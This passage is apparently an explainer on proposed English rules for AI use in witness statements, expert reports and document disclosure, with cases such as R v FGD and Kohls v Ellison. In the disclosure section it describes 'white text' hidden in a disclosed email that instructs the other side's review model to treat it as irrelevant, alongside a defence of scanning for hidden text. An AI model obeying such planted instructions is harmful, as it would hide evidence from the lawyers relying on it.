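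English courts already forbid witness coaching, which is training a witness on the disputed events or her possible answers. They allow witness familiarisation, which is explaining how a trial works and who will ask questions. Dechert notes that the ban comes from a criminal case, *R v Momodou and Limani*, but also applies in civil cases. The production manager may therefore ask a chatbot where she will sit in court, but shouldn't ask it what to say about the burners.

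### The trial halted over AI coaching

In *R v FGD* (2026), also a criminal case, the Court of Appeal applied the ban to AI. The complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant's account of where they had been that night, and the next day they brought screenshots to support it. The judge then ordered a download of the complainant's phone.

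It contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, each with a suggested answer. The AI output included a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had produced the documents, but the Court of Appeal decided the case on the basis that it had.

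The trial judge ruled that this was coaching and that a fair trial was impossible, so he halted the proceedings. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. In July, So (2026), in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*, reported that the judges had suggested the police, prosecutors and rule-makers consider regulating AI in criminal proceedings.

The Court of Appeal gave two main reasons why a jury could have dealt with the coaching. The complainant had apparently given their main account in a recorded police interview years before using AI, so the AI could have affected only their answers in cross-examination. There was also a full record of what the AI had suggested, which is rare with human coaching. The jury could have read the documents, heard the complainant questioned about them, and received a strong warning from the judge.

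The first reason often wouldn't apply in a civil case. Nobody recorded the production manager on the day of the first run, so her written statement is her main account. If she used a chatbot before her interview, the judge may have no earlier version to compare her statement with. Her emails or texts from that day would be the best substitute.

The judges also said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence, and that a court might have to exclude the evidence in an extreme case. Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) advises civil litigators to take note. They should, because the new declaration would not cover AI use after the witness signs her statement. If the production manager signs in March and rehearses her answers with a chatbot in November, her declaration is still true, and only the ban on coaching would apply.

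### Is "influenced" too vague?

Lawyers are unsure what the word covers, Law360 reported. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) agreed that witnesses should use their own words, with AI limited to basic functions such as spelling and grammar. But it was concerned about requiring a declaration that AI had not generated content, because the documents a witness relies on may themselves be AI-generated, according to Legal Futures.

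For example, a technician might write the oven's maintenance log by dictating a few words to an app that turns them into full sentences. If the production manager reads the log before her interview, she may remember the details in the app's words. She has not used AI and may not know that the technician did.

The working group says the declaration concerns the resulting statement rather than the tool used to prepare it, and does not prevent anyone from using a particular product. A witness would therefore not have to identify every piece of AI in her word processor. She need not declare a spelling checker, for example, if it doesn't change the substance of her statement.

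Nobody can tell from a witness statement alone whether AI influenced it. Two witnesses might submit identical statements that the flame kept cutting out, one because she saw it and the other because a chatbot suggested it. The working group's test covers only the substance of the statement, but it doesn't specify how far back a witness must look for AI's influence or how small an influence she can ignore.

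The CPRC could deal with much of this by limiting the declaration to AI that the witness or her lawyers used for the case. The declaration would then not cover the maintenance log, since the technician did not write the log for the litigation. In the Business and Property Courts, the manager already has to list documents like this, so the seller could ask about the log separately.

The committee could also define influence as a change in what the witness says about a disputed fact. Correcting "me and Dev was stood" would not count, while the chatbot's suggestion about the flame would. But the witness would still have to work out what she would have said without AI, which people are bad at. It would be easier for her to say honestly whether she used AI to prepare the statement and what she used it for. Some witnesses would mention trivial uses and face pointless questions about them, but judges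 can stop those questions quickly.

### How the other side could find out

The seller's barrister can ask the production manager in cross-examination whether she used AI, who typed the statement, and what she means by "the rear of the chamber". If she doesn't recognise the phrase, the judge will doubt that it is hers. Cross-examination works less well if she has come to believe a chatbot's suggestion, because she will defend it sincerely. Most cases settle before trial, and in those she won't be cross-examined.

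Document history is often better evidence. The interview recording, the transcript and the drafts would show when "throughout" first appeared in the production manager's account. Proctor recommends that lawyers who use a chatbot to tidy a statement keep the first draft, in case they need to show that nobody added anything false. Material from a chatbot can reveal even more than a draft. In *FGD*, the two documents on the complainant's phone showed the suggested answers but not the complainant's prompts. A full chat log would contain both, but people can delete their logs.

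AI-text detectors, which estimate from patterns in the writing whether AI produced it, are much less useful. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 1,000 witness statements, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 36 AI-written statements and 48 others, so more than half of the witnesses it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether AI had changed the substance of a witness's evidence. It would flag a harmless correction to the grammar of a long statement, but miss the chatbot's suggestion about the flame, because the production manager repeated it in her own words. A judge should therefore treat a detector's result as, at most, a reason to ask questions.

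### Does privilege protect prompts and drafts?

Litigation privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications whose main purpose is to prepare for a court case. It usually covers a solicitor's drafts of a witness statement, and the bakery does not lose it just by sending the final version to the seller. The instructions the solicitor types into her firm's secure AI tool are probably privileged too, because they would reveal the draft and her thinking about the case.

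The production manager's own conversations with a public chatbot are less likely to be protected. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026), logs from public chatbots are not privileged, and a party may have to disclose them. A chatbot is not a lawyer, and the Court of Appeal warned in *FGD* that using AI could put personal information "into the public domain". A witness might have a better argument for privilege if the chatbot service kept her conversations private and she used it only to prepare for the case.

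If the logs are on the manager's own phone, the bakery may not control them, and the seller may need a court order against her personally. In *FGD*, the Court of Appeal was concerned that the phone download was so broad and intrusive, although it had produced highly relevant documents. A civil judge would have good reason to order disclosure of only the conversations about the oven.

So the seller may be able to see what the witness asked a chatbot at home, but not what her solicitor asked an AI tool at work. The declaration is therefore most valuable for AI use inside law firms, which the other side has the fewest ways to check. Before the witness signs, her solicitor must also tell her honestly what the firm's software did.

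### What could happen to a witness who signs a false declaration

A witness who signs a statement of truth without an honest belief in the facts already risks contempt proceedings, though bringing them requires the court's permission. The CPRC should put the AI declaration in the part of the document that the statement of truth verifies, to make sure contempt covers the declaration too.

A vague declaration would be hard to enforce through contempt proceedings. If the production manager thought a rewritten sentence was only a grammar correction, she honestly believed her declaration, even if it was wrong. Contempt proceedings would work only against someone who clearly lied, for instance by denying that a chatbot had written the whole statement.

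The more realistic danger is that the judge gives her evidence less weight or excludes it. PD 57AC expressly preserves the court's general power to control, exclude or limit evidence from witnesses of fact. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* describes a 2026 civil case, *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, in which the High Court rejected all of a witness's evidence, including his written statement. Someone had been coaching him during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone. If the production manager is the only person who watched the oven's first run, the bakery could lose the case without her evidence.

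### Witnesses who need a translation

A witness who does not speak English well should make her statement in her own language. Under PD 32, the party who wants to use the statement must file the original with the court, and the translator must sign the original and certify the English version.

The court needs the original statement because it contains the words the witness approved. A Polish fitter who installed the oven might write "palnik gasł" (the burner kept going out), which differs by one letter from "palnik zgasł" (the burner went out once). If an AI tool confuses the two, the English statement will still read naturally, so the judge will have no reason to suspect a mistake. Somebody who reads Polish can find the mistake in seconds, but only if they have the original.

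An AI tool can produce the translation, but it cannot take responsibility for a certificate. A human translator could check the AI translation against the Polish original and then certify it. It is unclear whether the CPRC will require this.

If the fitter writes his statement in Polish without AI, the CPRC could let him sign the declaration on the original. The declaration would then cover only his own account, and the translator's certificate would cover the English translation.

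Working in the other direction is much riskier. A solicitor who speaks no Polish might interview the fitter through an AI interpreter, draft the statement in English, and use AI to translate it into Polish for the fitter to sign. The Polish text would look like an original but would be a translation of the solicitor's draft. The fitter could not safely declare that AI had no influence on it, and the other side could not check it against his own words unless the solicitor had kept a recording of the interview.

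## What would an expert witness have to declare?

The bakery's engineer could use AI to help work out why the oven was slow. If AI generated or influenced the substance of her report, she would have to tell the court in enough detail for the seller and the judge to test her conclusions. The production manager would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of her statement.

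### What experts already owe the court

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR) governs expert evidence. A party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, and the court should allow only the evidence it reasonably needs. Under rule 35.3, an expert must help the court on matters within her expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay her. If the engineer finds that the burners were fine and the bakery's staff had overloaded the oven, she has to say so.

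PD 35 requires the report to be the expert's own independent work. She must consider facts that count against her opinion, and say when a question falls outside her field or when she doesn't have enough information for a firm view. She must list the literature and other material she relied on. If someone else carried out a test for her, she must identify them, give their qualifications and say whether she supervised them. In her statement of truth, she confirms that the opinions in the report are her true and complete professional opinions.

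Part 35 contains no guidance on AI, as the law firm Kennedys noted during the consultation in February (*AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*). Some existing requirements come close to covering it. If the engineer relied on an AI analysis of the maintenance log, she arguably has to list it as "other material". But the requirement about tests is written for tests done by a qualified person. If software estimated the height of the flame from a video, she has no person's name or qualifications to give, and PD 35 doesn't specify what to give instead.

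### Why an expert may rely on AI

The production manager's evidence is valuable because she was standing next to the oven. The engineer was not there, so she bases her opinion on measurements, drawings, published research and tests that other people may have carried out. The court accepts this because she can explain each step and the other side can check it. An AI calculation can be one of those steps. The Civil Justice Council accepted in its interim report that expert evidence may properly include AI-generated material, as long as the expert identifies and explains it.

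The opinion still has to be the engineer's own. Suppose she asks a chatbot why the oven is slow, finds the answer convincing and puts it in her report. Disclosing this would be honest but not enough, because the seller's barrister cannot cross-examine the chatbot, and the engineer can defend its reasoning only if she has worked through it herself. The barrister James McCreath made a similar point to experts in 2025, according to RICS, the professional body for surveyors. He was happy for them to use AI for a first draft of complex factual material, but not as a substitute for checking the detail, because "the court cares about what you think".

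### When the duty would apply

According to Local Government Lawyer, experts would have to declare any AI that generated or influenced the substantive content of their report. Under the narrower rule that So describes, they would disclose AI that produced or informed a significant part of it. The difference could matter for the engineer, whose report may run to 40 pages and depend on one figure, the heat output of the burners. If AI calculated that figure, it influenced very little of the text but possibly the whole result. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) should avoid any threshold based on how much of the report AI affected.

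Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, took a broad view at the Bond Solon Expert Witness Conference in early November 2026, warning experts about AI tools that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. Her wording would probably cover a literature search. If the engineer uses an AI tool to find research on burner sizes and reads all ten papers it returns, she has formed her own view of those papers, but the tool's search determined which ones she saw. The disclosure would take one sentence, so an expert who is unsure should include it.

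If a report had no declaration, readers couldn't tell whether the expert had not used AI, had used it only for spelling, or had forgotten about the new rule. The CPRC could avoid this by requiring every expert to answer a yes-or-no question about AI, and to give details only if the answer is yes.

### How much detail, and in which texts

According to Legal Futures, experts would have to give enough detail under the final report for their evidence to be tested. Smith said in her speech that this might include the method the expert used, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, the name of the tool. So the working group seems to have dropped its February proposal that experts should always name their tools.

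The tool's name matters most when nobody can check the result without knowing how the tool works. If the engineer uses AI to pull 900 temperature readings out of a scanned log, the seller's expert can compare the readings with the log, whatever software the engineer used. But if she uses an AI model to simulate how heat moves through the baking chamber, the result may depend on the model and even its version, so the seller's expert will need to know both.

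The declaration would go into the CPR, as Carolino reports, or into PD 35. The Expert Witness Institute, a membership body for experts, says good practice guidelines on AI would go into the 2014 *Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims*. Experts already have to confirm in their reports that they are aware of this guidance, so they could not easily claim later that nobody had told them how to use AI properly.

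### An illustration: the valuer's declaration

Two brothers inherit a terraced house, and one wants to buy the other's share. They cannot agree on what the house is worth, and the case goes to court. The selling brother instructs a valuer, who looks for comparables, meaning recent sales of similar houses nearby. She uses AI to sort 412 sale records.

Her declaration might read as follows. This is an illustration and not official wording.

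> I used a generative AI tool to sort 412 records of house sales within a mile of the property. I asked it to select terraced houses of similar size and condition, and it selected 38. I read all 38 records and relied on 11 of them. I also read 50 records that I chose at random from the 374 it had rejected. I found one that it should have selected, and I have relied on that sale too. I consider the tool suitable for sorting records by their written descriptions. The valuation is my own, and I did not use the tool to estimate any value. I have kept my instructions to the tool and its full output, and can provide them on request.

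The other brother's valuer can use this to estimate how many records the tool wrongly rejected. One mistake in 50 is an error rate of 2%, which suggests about six of the 324 records that nobody read. With such a small sample, the real number could be anywhere from zero to more than 30, so he asks for the rejected records and reads them himself.

Say he finds six more comparables, all described as "in need of modernisation", which sold for £280,000 on average. The twelve sales in the first report averaged £312,000, and adding these six lowers the average to about £301,000. A valuer would not simply take an average, but the judge can now usefully consider whether the brothers' house is closer to the modernised houses or the dated ones.

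Without the declaration, the first report would have listed twelve real sales, all accurately described. PD 35 requires experts to list the material they relied on, and the six missing sales would not have been on that list. The other valuer might have found them in his own search, but he would have had no particular reason to suspect the selection was skewed.

The CPR already give him ways to follow up. Under rule 35.6, a party can put written questions to the other side's expert, normally within 28 days of receiving the report and only to clarify it. The party who instructed the expert initially pays her fees for answering, so the selling brother has a financial reason to want a complete declaration. The court can also order the two valuers to meet and write down what they agree and disagree about. If the judge allows the experts to give evidence in person at trial, barristers can cross-examine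 them.

The last sentence of the declaration matters because an AI tool may sort the same records differently the next time, so the other valuer needs the original output as well as the instructions. It is also unclear whether he could force her to hand them over, because drafts of an expert's report are usually privileged and her lawyers might argue that her exchanges with an AI tool are too. An expert who offers the instructions and output from the start saves both brothers the cost of that argument.

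### Kohls v Ellison: an AI expert's false citations

The interim report used an American case to show why disclosure matters. In *Kohls v Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) meant to harm political candidates or sway elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General defended the law with a written declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, about the threats from AI and deepfakes.

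Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to help draft the declaration. It cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for another, according to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025). The Attorney General asked to correct it. On 10 January 2025 the federal court in Minnesota refused to consider the declaration and did not let the state submit a new one (Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*).

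The state therefore lost all of this expert's evidence, including the parts that were correct, because of three bad citations. The ruling was harsh on the state, whose lawyers had not written the declaration, but a judge who can't trust an expert's footnotes has little reason to trust the things that are harder to check. Even experts who know how AI systems fail have to look up their sources. This expert's own subject was AI and misinformation, and Super Lawyers describes a similar problem that year in *Concord Music Group v Anthropic*, where the report came from a data scientist at Anthropic, an AI company.

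A duty to disclose might have helped. If Hancock had written that GPT-4o helped draft the document, the Attorney General's lawyers would probably have asked whether he had checked the citations. But an expert could do what Smith suggested, describing her method and confirming that AI was appropriate, without mentioning any checks. The CPRC should require experts to say how they verified the AI's output. The most useful information for the other side in the valuer's declaration was that she had read 50 of the rejected records and found a mistake.

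### Cornwall Council v M: the social worker who used Copilot

An English judge dealt with an expert's use of AI in *Cornwall Council v M & Ors* [2026] EWFC 306. This was a family case, so Part 35 did not apply, but family courts have similar rules for experts. An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives or friends who might care for the children, and a further report. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and that the evidence could not be given considerable weight.

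A parenting assessment depends heavily on the assessor's own judgement. The social worker meets the parents, watches how they behave with their children and decides what that behaviour means. Suppose the report says that a mother "struggles to prioritise" her child's needs. The judge cannot tell whether the social worker chose those words from professional judgement after three visits, or Copilot produced them because reports of this kind often contain them. If Copilot produced them, they may not describe this mother at all. Using the same software to sort records for a valuer's report would do much less damage, because anyone can compare the sorted list with the original records.

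With the new declaration, the court would have known about Copilot from the start, when there might still have been time to ask for a new assessment or question the social worker about the old one. The declaration would not have made the evidence any stronger, and disclosing the use of AI does not guarantee that a judge will accept evidence influenced by it.

The consequences were milder than in Minnesota, where the court excluded the evidence, even though AI seems to have contributed more to the social worker's reports than the three wrong citations in the Minnesota case. One likely reason is that a family court has to decide where a child will live, and having less information makes it harder to decide well. A civil judge could more easily do without an expert in a dispute about an oven, and the bakery might then be unable to prove why the oven was slow.

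### How many experts use AI

The best-known figures come from Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses. Its *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), produced with the Law Society Gazette, collected answers online from 525 experts between 1 and 22 September 2025. The interim report quoted the survey's finding that 20% of respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

Most of those who had used AI did so for research, according to Kennedys' *AI*, a commentary on the survey. Others used it to rephrase their writing, check grammar and spelling, or calculate results from data. Under the October test, an expert would have to declare using AI for a calculation that went into her opinion, but not for a spelling check. The survey therefore cannot show how many experts would have had to make a declaration.

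The respondents also chose to take part, and people who answer an online survey about expert work may not be typical of experts. Some may not have admitted to using AI, and Bond Solon thought the fairly low figure was probably due to fear of criticism. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and AI has improved so much since then that the true share is now probably well above 20%.

Kennedys reports that 89% of the experts surveyed thought expert witnesses in the UK needed specific guidance on AI. This suggests that experts would not see the recommendation as an unwelcome burden, although they were asked about guidance, not a compulsory declaration.

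In answer to another question, 14% of experts said they would accept a case in which the solicitor insisted on giving them an AI-written draft report. Mr Justice Waksman, who headed the Technology and Construction Court, told Bond Solon's 2025 conference that a solicitor who did this would commit "a gross breach of duty", according to Solicitor News. He also could not see how it could be appropriate for the expert to accept.

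He was right, and a declaration would not change that. If the bakery's solicitor sends the engineer an AI draft that blames the burners, she starts with the conclusion her client wants and has to argue herself out of it. Her report would no longer be independent in the way PD 35 requires, even if she disclosed the draft and rewrote every sentence. The new declaration should still cover AI used by a solicitor or an assistant, because otherwise an expert could truthfully say that she had not used any herself.

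### Smith's advice to declare now

In a keynote speech at the November conference, Smith urged experts to start disclosing their use of AI without waiting for the new rule. Experts who ignore this advice break no rule, although So's article calls it an instruction. But Smith warned that experts who fail to indicate their use of AI properly could face searching questions in cross-examination. An engineer who first admits in the witness box that she used AI will look as if she had something to hide, even if she used it sensibly.

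She reasoned that AI has not changed an expert's duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence. She saw the main danger as the "erosion of independent judgment", in which experts gradually let AI form their opinions. A declaration can do little about that, because experts may sincerely believe an opinion is their own when they have only agreed with the AI's. The risk is greatest when the AI is usually right, because experts then get out of the habit of disagreeing with it. They could protect themselves by writing down their provisional views before using an AI tool, which would also give them a good answer in cross-examination.

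Smith also advised experts to check, when they receive their instructions, whether intellectual property, data protection or regulatory rules prevent them from using AI on the case, and to tell the solicitor what they intend to do even if the solicitor hasn't asked. The Expert Witness Institute's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* gives similar advice and suggests recording the agreed uses in the expert's contract. It warns that AI tools generally keep the information people enter, and that their providers may use it to provide services to others. If the engineer uploads the seller's burner drawings to a public chatbot, she may have given a company confidential designs that she received only for this case, and declaring her use of AI later would not reverse that.

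According to Kennedys, The Academy of Experts, another professional body, issued its *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 30 January 2026, more than two weeks before the consultation opened. Tanna and Bridge explain in *AI in the witness box* that the guidance sorts uses of AI by risk and sets out when and how experts can use them safely while complying with their duties to the court. Sorting uses by risk helps an expert decide what to do before she starts work. The working group's test depends on the result, so she can apply it only once she has a draft. The revised 2014 guidance could usefully include both approaches.

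Separate guidance from each profession could leave some experts with conflicting advice. Mosby reported that when the consultation opened, the Expert Witness Institute asked its members how experts should deal with inconsistencies between the professional bodies they belong to. A surveyor who is also an engineer might find that one body lets her use AI to draft a section of her report and the other advises against it. There is no general system of regulation for expert witnesses, so only a court rule would apply to all of them. The Law Society Gazette reported in 2025 that two former ministers, Dominic Grieve and Jack Straw, had called for a system of regulation because trials sometimes depend on self-appointed experts who may lack the necessary knowledge and impartiality.

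The working group also wanted to prevent either side's expert from having an unfair advantage. Suppose the seller's engineer uses AI to compare the bakery's oven with the service records of 3,000 others, while the bakery's engineer reads 40 records by hand. The larger comparison looks more impressive, but the bakery's engineer can't tell whether it is better unless she knows how the AI selected and read the records. Disclosure would let her look for mistakes, but she would still need time and money to do so. If the seller can pay for the larger comparison and the bakery can't pay anyone to check it, a declaration will not make the contest equal. The judge could help by ordering the seller's engineer to hand over the records in a format the other side's software can read.

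## What does the report say about using AI to find documents for disclosure?

Legal Futures reports that the working group made its proposed guidance on disclosure "subject to the outcome" of the separate review of PD 57AD. That review is unfinished, but English courts have allowed machine learning in disclosure since 2016, so there is already considerable practice to draw on.

### What each side must hand over

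In disclosure, each side identifies the documents relevant to the dispute and makes them available to the other. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, a document can be an email, a voicemail, a deleted file or the metadata attached to any of these. A party must disclose the documents it knows will damage its own case, even if the judge makes no order about disclosure. The seller of the oven therefore has to hand over the email in which he admitted it was slow.

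A judge can also order a search. The most common order, Model D, requires a reasonable and proportionate search for documents likely to help or harm either side on the main disputed issues. PD 57AD does not apply in the County Court. Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs disclosure there, and the usual duty is also to make a reasonable search.

The bakery's solicitor can read 600 pages herself. A large company may have millions of documents, and what the other side sees then depends largely on how they are searched.

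### Why a judge approved machine learning in Pyrrho

*Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016) was the first English judgment on using AI to find documents for disclosure. The claimants accused a company's former directors of arranging improper payments, and most of the evidence was on the company's back-up tapes. The tapes held more than 17.6 million files, or about 3.1 million after duplicates were removed.

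Paying people to read all the documents would have cost at least several million pounds. Estimates for using software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees of roughly £16,000 to £21,000. With hosting for the 16 months until trial, the total would be about £430,000 to £800,000, in a case worth tens of millions. The parties had agreed to use the software, the rules didn't prohibit it, and there was time to try something else if it failed.

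Matthews also expected the software to be more consistent than people, because it would apply one senior lawyer's approach to every document, while dozens or even hundreds of junior reviewers would each apply their own. But if the senior lawyer misunderstands an issue, the software repeats the mistake across all 3.1 million documents.

### How technology-assisted review works

Lawyers call this kind of search technology-assisted review (TAR). The version in *Pyrrho* is also known as predictive coding.

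Suppose a bakery chain is in a lawsuit over a slow model of oven it bought for 60 shops, and has 100,000 emails, messages and maintenance records. The two sides first agree whose documents to search, for which dates, and how much error they will accept. They set aside files with little or no text, such as photographs of the burners, for people to check.

A lawyer then reads a sample and labels each document relevant or not relevant. The proposed sample in *Pyrrho* was 1,600 to 1,800 documents. Matthews thought it best for a single senior lawyer who had mastered the issues to label the whole sample. In another English case, *Triumph Controls*, the judge criticised a party for leaving "ten paralegals and four associates" to oversee its computer-assisted review, according to Lighthouse's *Legal and AI*.

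The software finds which words and concepts go with the lawyer's labels and uses them to score the remaining documents. Documents above a chosen score count as relevant. Reviewers then check samples of the results without seeing the software's answers. Where their answers differ from the software's, a senior reviewer decides which is right, and the corrections go back into the software. The lawyers repeat this until the number of differences falls to the agreed level. The evidence in *Pyrrho* suggested this would take 8 to 12 batches.

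The lawyers can also run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software rejected to see what it missed.

### Measuring the search: recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Precision is the share of the documents it found that are relevant. Suppose 5,000 of the chain's 100,000 documents are relevant. The table shows what could happen with two cut-off scores.

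| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the software marks as relevant | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Of these, really relevant | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| Relevant documents missed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Recall | 80% | 92% |
| Precision | 67% | 38% |

With the low cut-off, someone has to read 6,000 more documents to find another 600 relevant ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the claim, so the rules refer to a proportionate search rather than a complete one.

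In a real case the lawyers wouldn't know that there are 5,000 relevant documents, so they would have to estimate recall. With the high cut-off, the software rejected 94,000 documents. Suppose the lawyers read 1,500 of these at random and find that 16 are relevant, a little over 1%. That suggests the software missed about 1,000 relevant documents, which puts recall at about 80%. But this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 16 documents. Allowing for chance (with a 95% confidence interval), the software may have missed between about 570 and 1,630 relevant documents, so recall could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. A party that reports "80% recall" should also give this range.

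Recall also gives every document equal weight. If the seller's admission is among the 1,000 missing documents, the bakeries may lose a case they should have won, even though the recall figure is good.

People miss documents as well. Matthews quoted an Irish judgment that cited results from a 2009 research exercise, in which manual review averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision, compared with 76.7% and 84.7% for TAR. These results are far too old to show how today's tools perform, but they are a good reason not to assume that manual review is better.

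### What changes with a language model

With a large language model, the lawyer writes instructions, called a prompt, instead of labelling documents to train the software. The prompt might be "Mark a document as relevant if it discusses how fast any of the ovens baked, or why." She tries it on a sample, sees where the model went wrong and rewords the prompt until she is satisfied. Then she runs it on all 100,000 documents. Lawyers can also use generative AI to look for privileged documents and to black out confidential passages, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure in England and Wales*.

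Using AI to find documents for disclosure is probably cheaper than paying lawyers to read them. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both generative AI review and on-site review by lawyers put AI review in a lower price band per document. The survey was small and did not measure quality.

The Civil Justice Council was concerned in its interim report that AI involves "a much-reduced level of human oversight". People are needed to test and validate the prompt, but the final search can run without them. Human oversight was already limited with the older software. In *Pyrrho*, nobody was going to read all 3.1 million documents, and repeated checks of samples protected the other side. A language model needs the same checks. The danger is that lawyers will skip them, because the model produces plausible answers from the first prompt,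 while the older software was no use until a lawyer had trained it.

PD 57AD already requires some human work, whatever software is used. Lawyers must review any claim to privilege and satisfy themselves that it is proper. If they black out part of a document, they must confirm that a lawyer with control of the disclosure process has reviewed the redaction. The party, or a lawyer with the party's written authority, must sign a Disclosure Certificate. Anyone who signs a false certificate without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt.

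The duty to disclose known adverse documents is harder to apply. A company "knows" about a document if a person responsible for the events or the litigation is aware of it. If a model flags an email as damaging and nobody opens it, it is unclear whether the company knows about it. This matters more when the judge has ordered disclosure only of known adverse documents, because a party could then gain by not looking at its own results. Under an order for a full search, the company must disclose the email anyway. The revised rules should treat a party as knowing about any document its software has flagged as damaging, at least until somebody has read the document and disagreed.

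Language models also make it possible to cheat. The Civil Justice Council warned about "white text", hidden in a document so that software can read it but people can't see it. The seller could hand over an email with a hidden instruction to treat the email as irrelevant, hoping that the bakeries' model would follow it. The bakeries' lawyers could guard against this by searching for hidden text before starting the review.

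### Should the other side see the prompts?

The Council recognised in February that parties might argue about whether they must share their prompts, how they refined them, and the sample documents used to test them. It did not decide whether they must. It knew of no dispute about AI in disclosure that had needed a judge, and had heard anecdotally that parties were cooperating.

The best reason to share a prompt is that testing may not reveal a mistaken idea of what is relevant. Suppose the bakeries' lawyer thinks only complaints about baking speed matter. Her prompt leaves out the burners, and when she checks the sample, she marks emails about them as irrelevant too. The model's results match hers almost perfectly, so her recall figure looks excellent. The seller's lawyer would spot the mistake as soon as he read the prompt.

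But the bakeries' lawyer may claim privilege for her prompt, and arguments about prompts could cost more than the search. In *Schulte v LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, a federal court in California applied the established principles for TAR to generative AI. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), the decision shows that American courts still resist "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to investigate the other side's search, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency in what it produced. The seller can't easily point to a deficiency when he has never seen the missing emails.

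English parties already exchange much of this information when they list their proposed keywords and search methods in a joint form. A prompt serves much the same purpose as a list of keywords. It would be reasonable to require every party that uses AI to disclose its definition of relevance and its test results, including sample sizes. The exact prompts and the sample documents could stay private unless the results looked wrong.

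WilmerHale also expects courts to let parties use search terms to reduce the number of documents before the AI review. That saves money, but it can make recall look better than it is. If staff at the bakeries called the ovens "the beasts", a search for "oven" would miss some of their messages. If the keywords keep 4,000 of the 5,000 relevant documents and the model finds 3,200 of those, recall is 80% for the documents the model received but 64% for the whole collection. The elusion test should therefore include documents that the keywords removed.

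### What PD 57AD requires now

Lawyers must cooperate to make disclosure reliable, efficient and cost-effective, "including through the use of technology". When the judge orders a search, the parties must discuss technology-assisted review (TAR) and try to agree whether and how to use it. If they can't agree, the judge can decide, and can order them to use particular software or to check samples.

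The joint form, the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*, requires parties who decide against technology-assisted review (TAR) to explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review. A party with a good reason can still have people review the documents. Collections of this size are "not uncommon", according to PLC Magazine's *Using AI disclosure roundtable discussion* (2026).

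The practice direction defines technology-assisted review (TAR) as all forms of document review done with the help of technology. On an ordinary reading this includes language models, though the drafters were thinking of predictive coding. Parties should keep a record of their method, including any TAR, so that they can explain it to the court. The official list of things to record does not mention prompts, but a careful lawyer would keep them, along with the model version and test results, because she may be unable to reproduce the search without them.

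### The revision

The Disclosure Review Working Group began in the summer of 2024 under Mr Justice Butcher. It is reviewing Practice Direction (PD) 57AD and the use of technology-assisted review and AI in disclosure, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Disclosure Review Working Group seeks views on disclosure under PD 57AD*.

The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Most of the 215 respondents practised in London. Only 19% thought the reforms now in PD 57AD had been a success, and 64% disagreed. Two-thirds said that disclosure took up a larger share of the cost of a case than before. In 20 examples, the cost per document disclosed ranged from £4 to £333. Respondents most often blamed the procedural work, including the joint form, which parties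 may spend a lot of money negotiating before they know what documents exist.

Using AI to read documents faster cannot fix that, and it could make it worse if the parties also have to negotiate prompts and validation in the same form. Of the respondents, 47% already thought there were more contested applications about disclosure than under Part 31, and 9% thought there were fewer.

33% of respondents wanted TAR or AI to be compulsory above a certain number of documents, though they disagreed about the number, and 67% opposed any such threshold. The majority was probably right, because a fixed number would soon be out of date, and 60,000 nearly identical invoices may be easier to deal with than 5,000 handwritten notes. Some respondents wanted clearer guidance on which uses of AI are acceptable and what validation they need. Possible reforms from the survey include clarifying whether AI counts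 as TAR, dealing with prompts, and writing a best practice guide that could become part of PD 57AD.

In July 2026 the group ruled out a simple return to Part 31. It aimed to propose a simpler version of PD 57AD and hoped to consult on its recommendations later that year or in early 2027.

The review concerns the Business and Property Courts, but parties in the County Court can use the same AI tools under Part 31. If the Civil Procedure Rule Committee only copies the group's conclusions into the new practice direction on AI, a solicitor with 20,000 emails in a County Court case will still have no guidance on how to test a prompt. A short passage on sampling and record-keeping for all civil courts would help, and the committee could write it without waiting for the review.

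## What should happen when people without a lawyer use AI?

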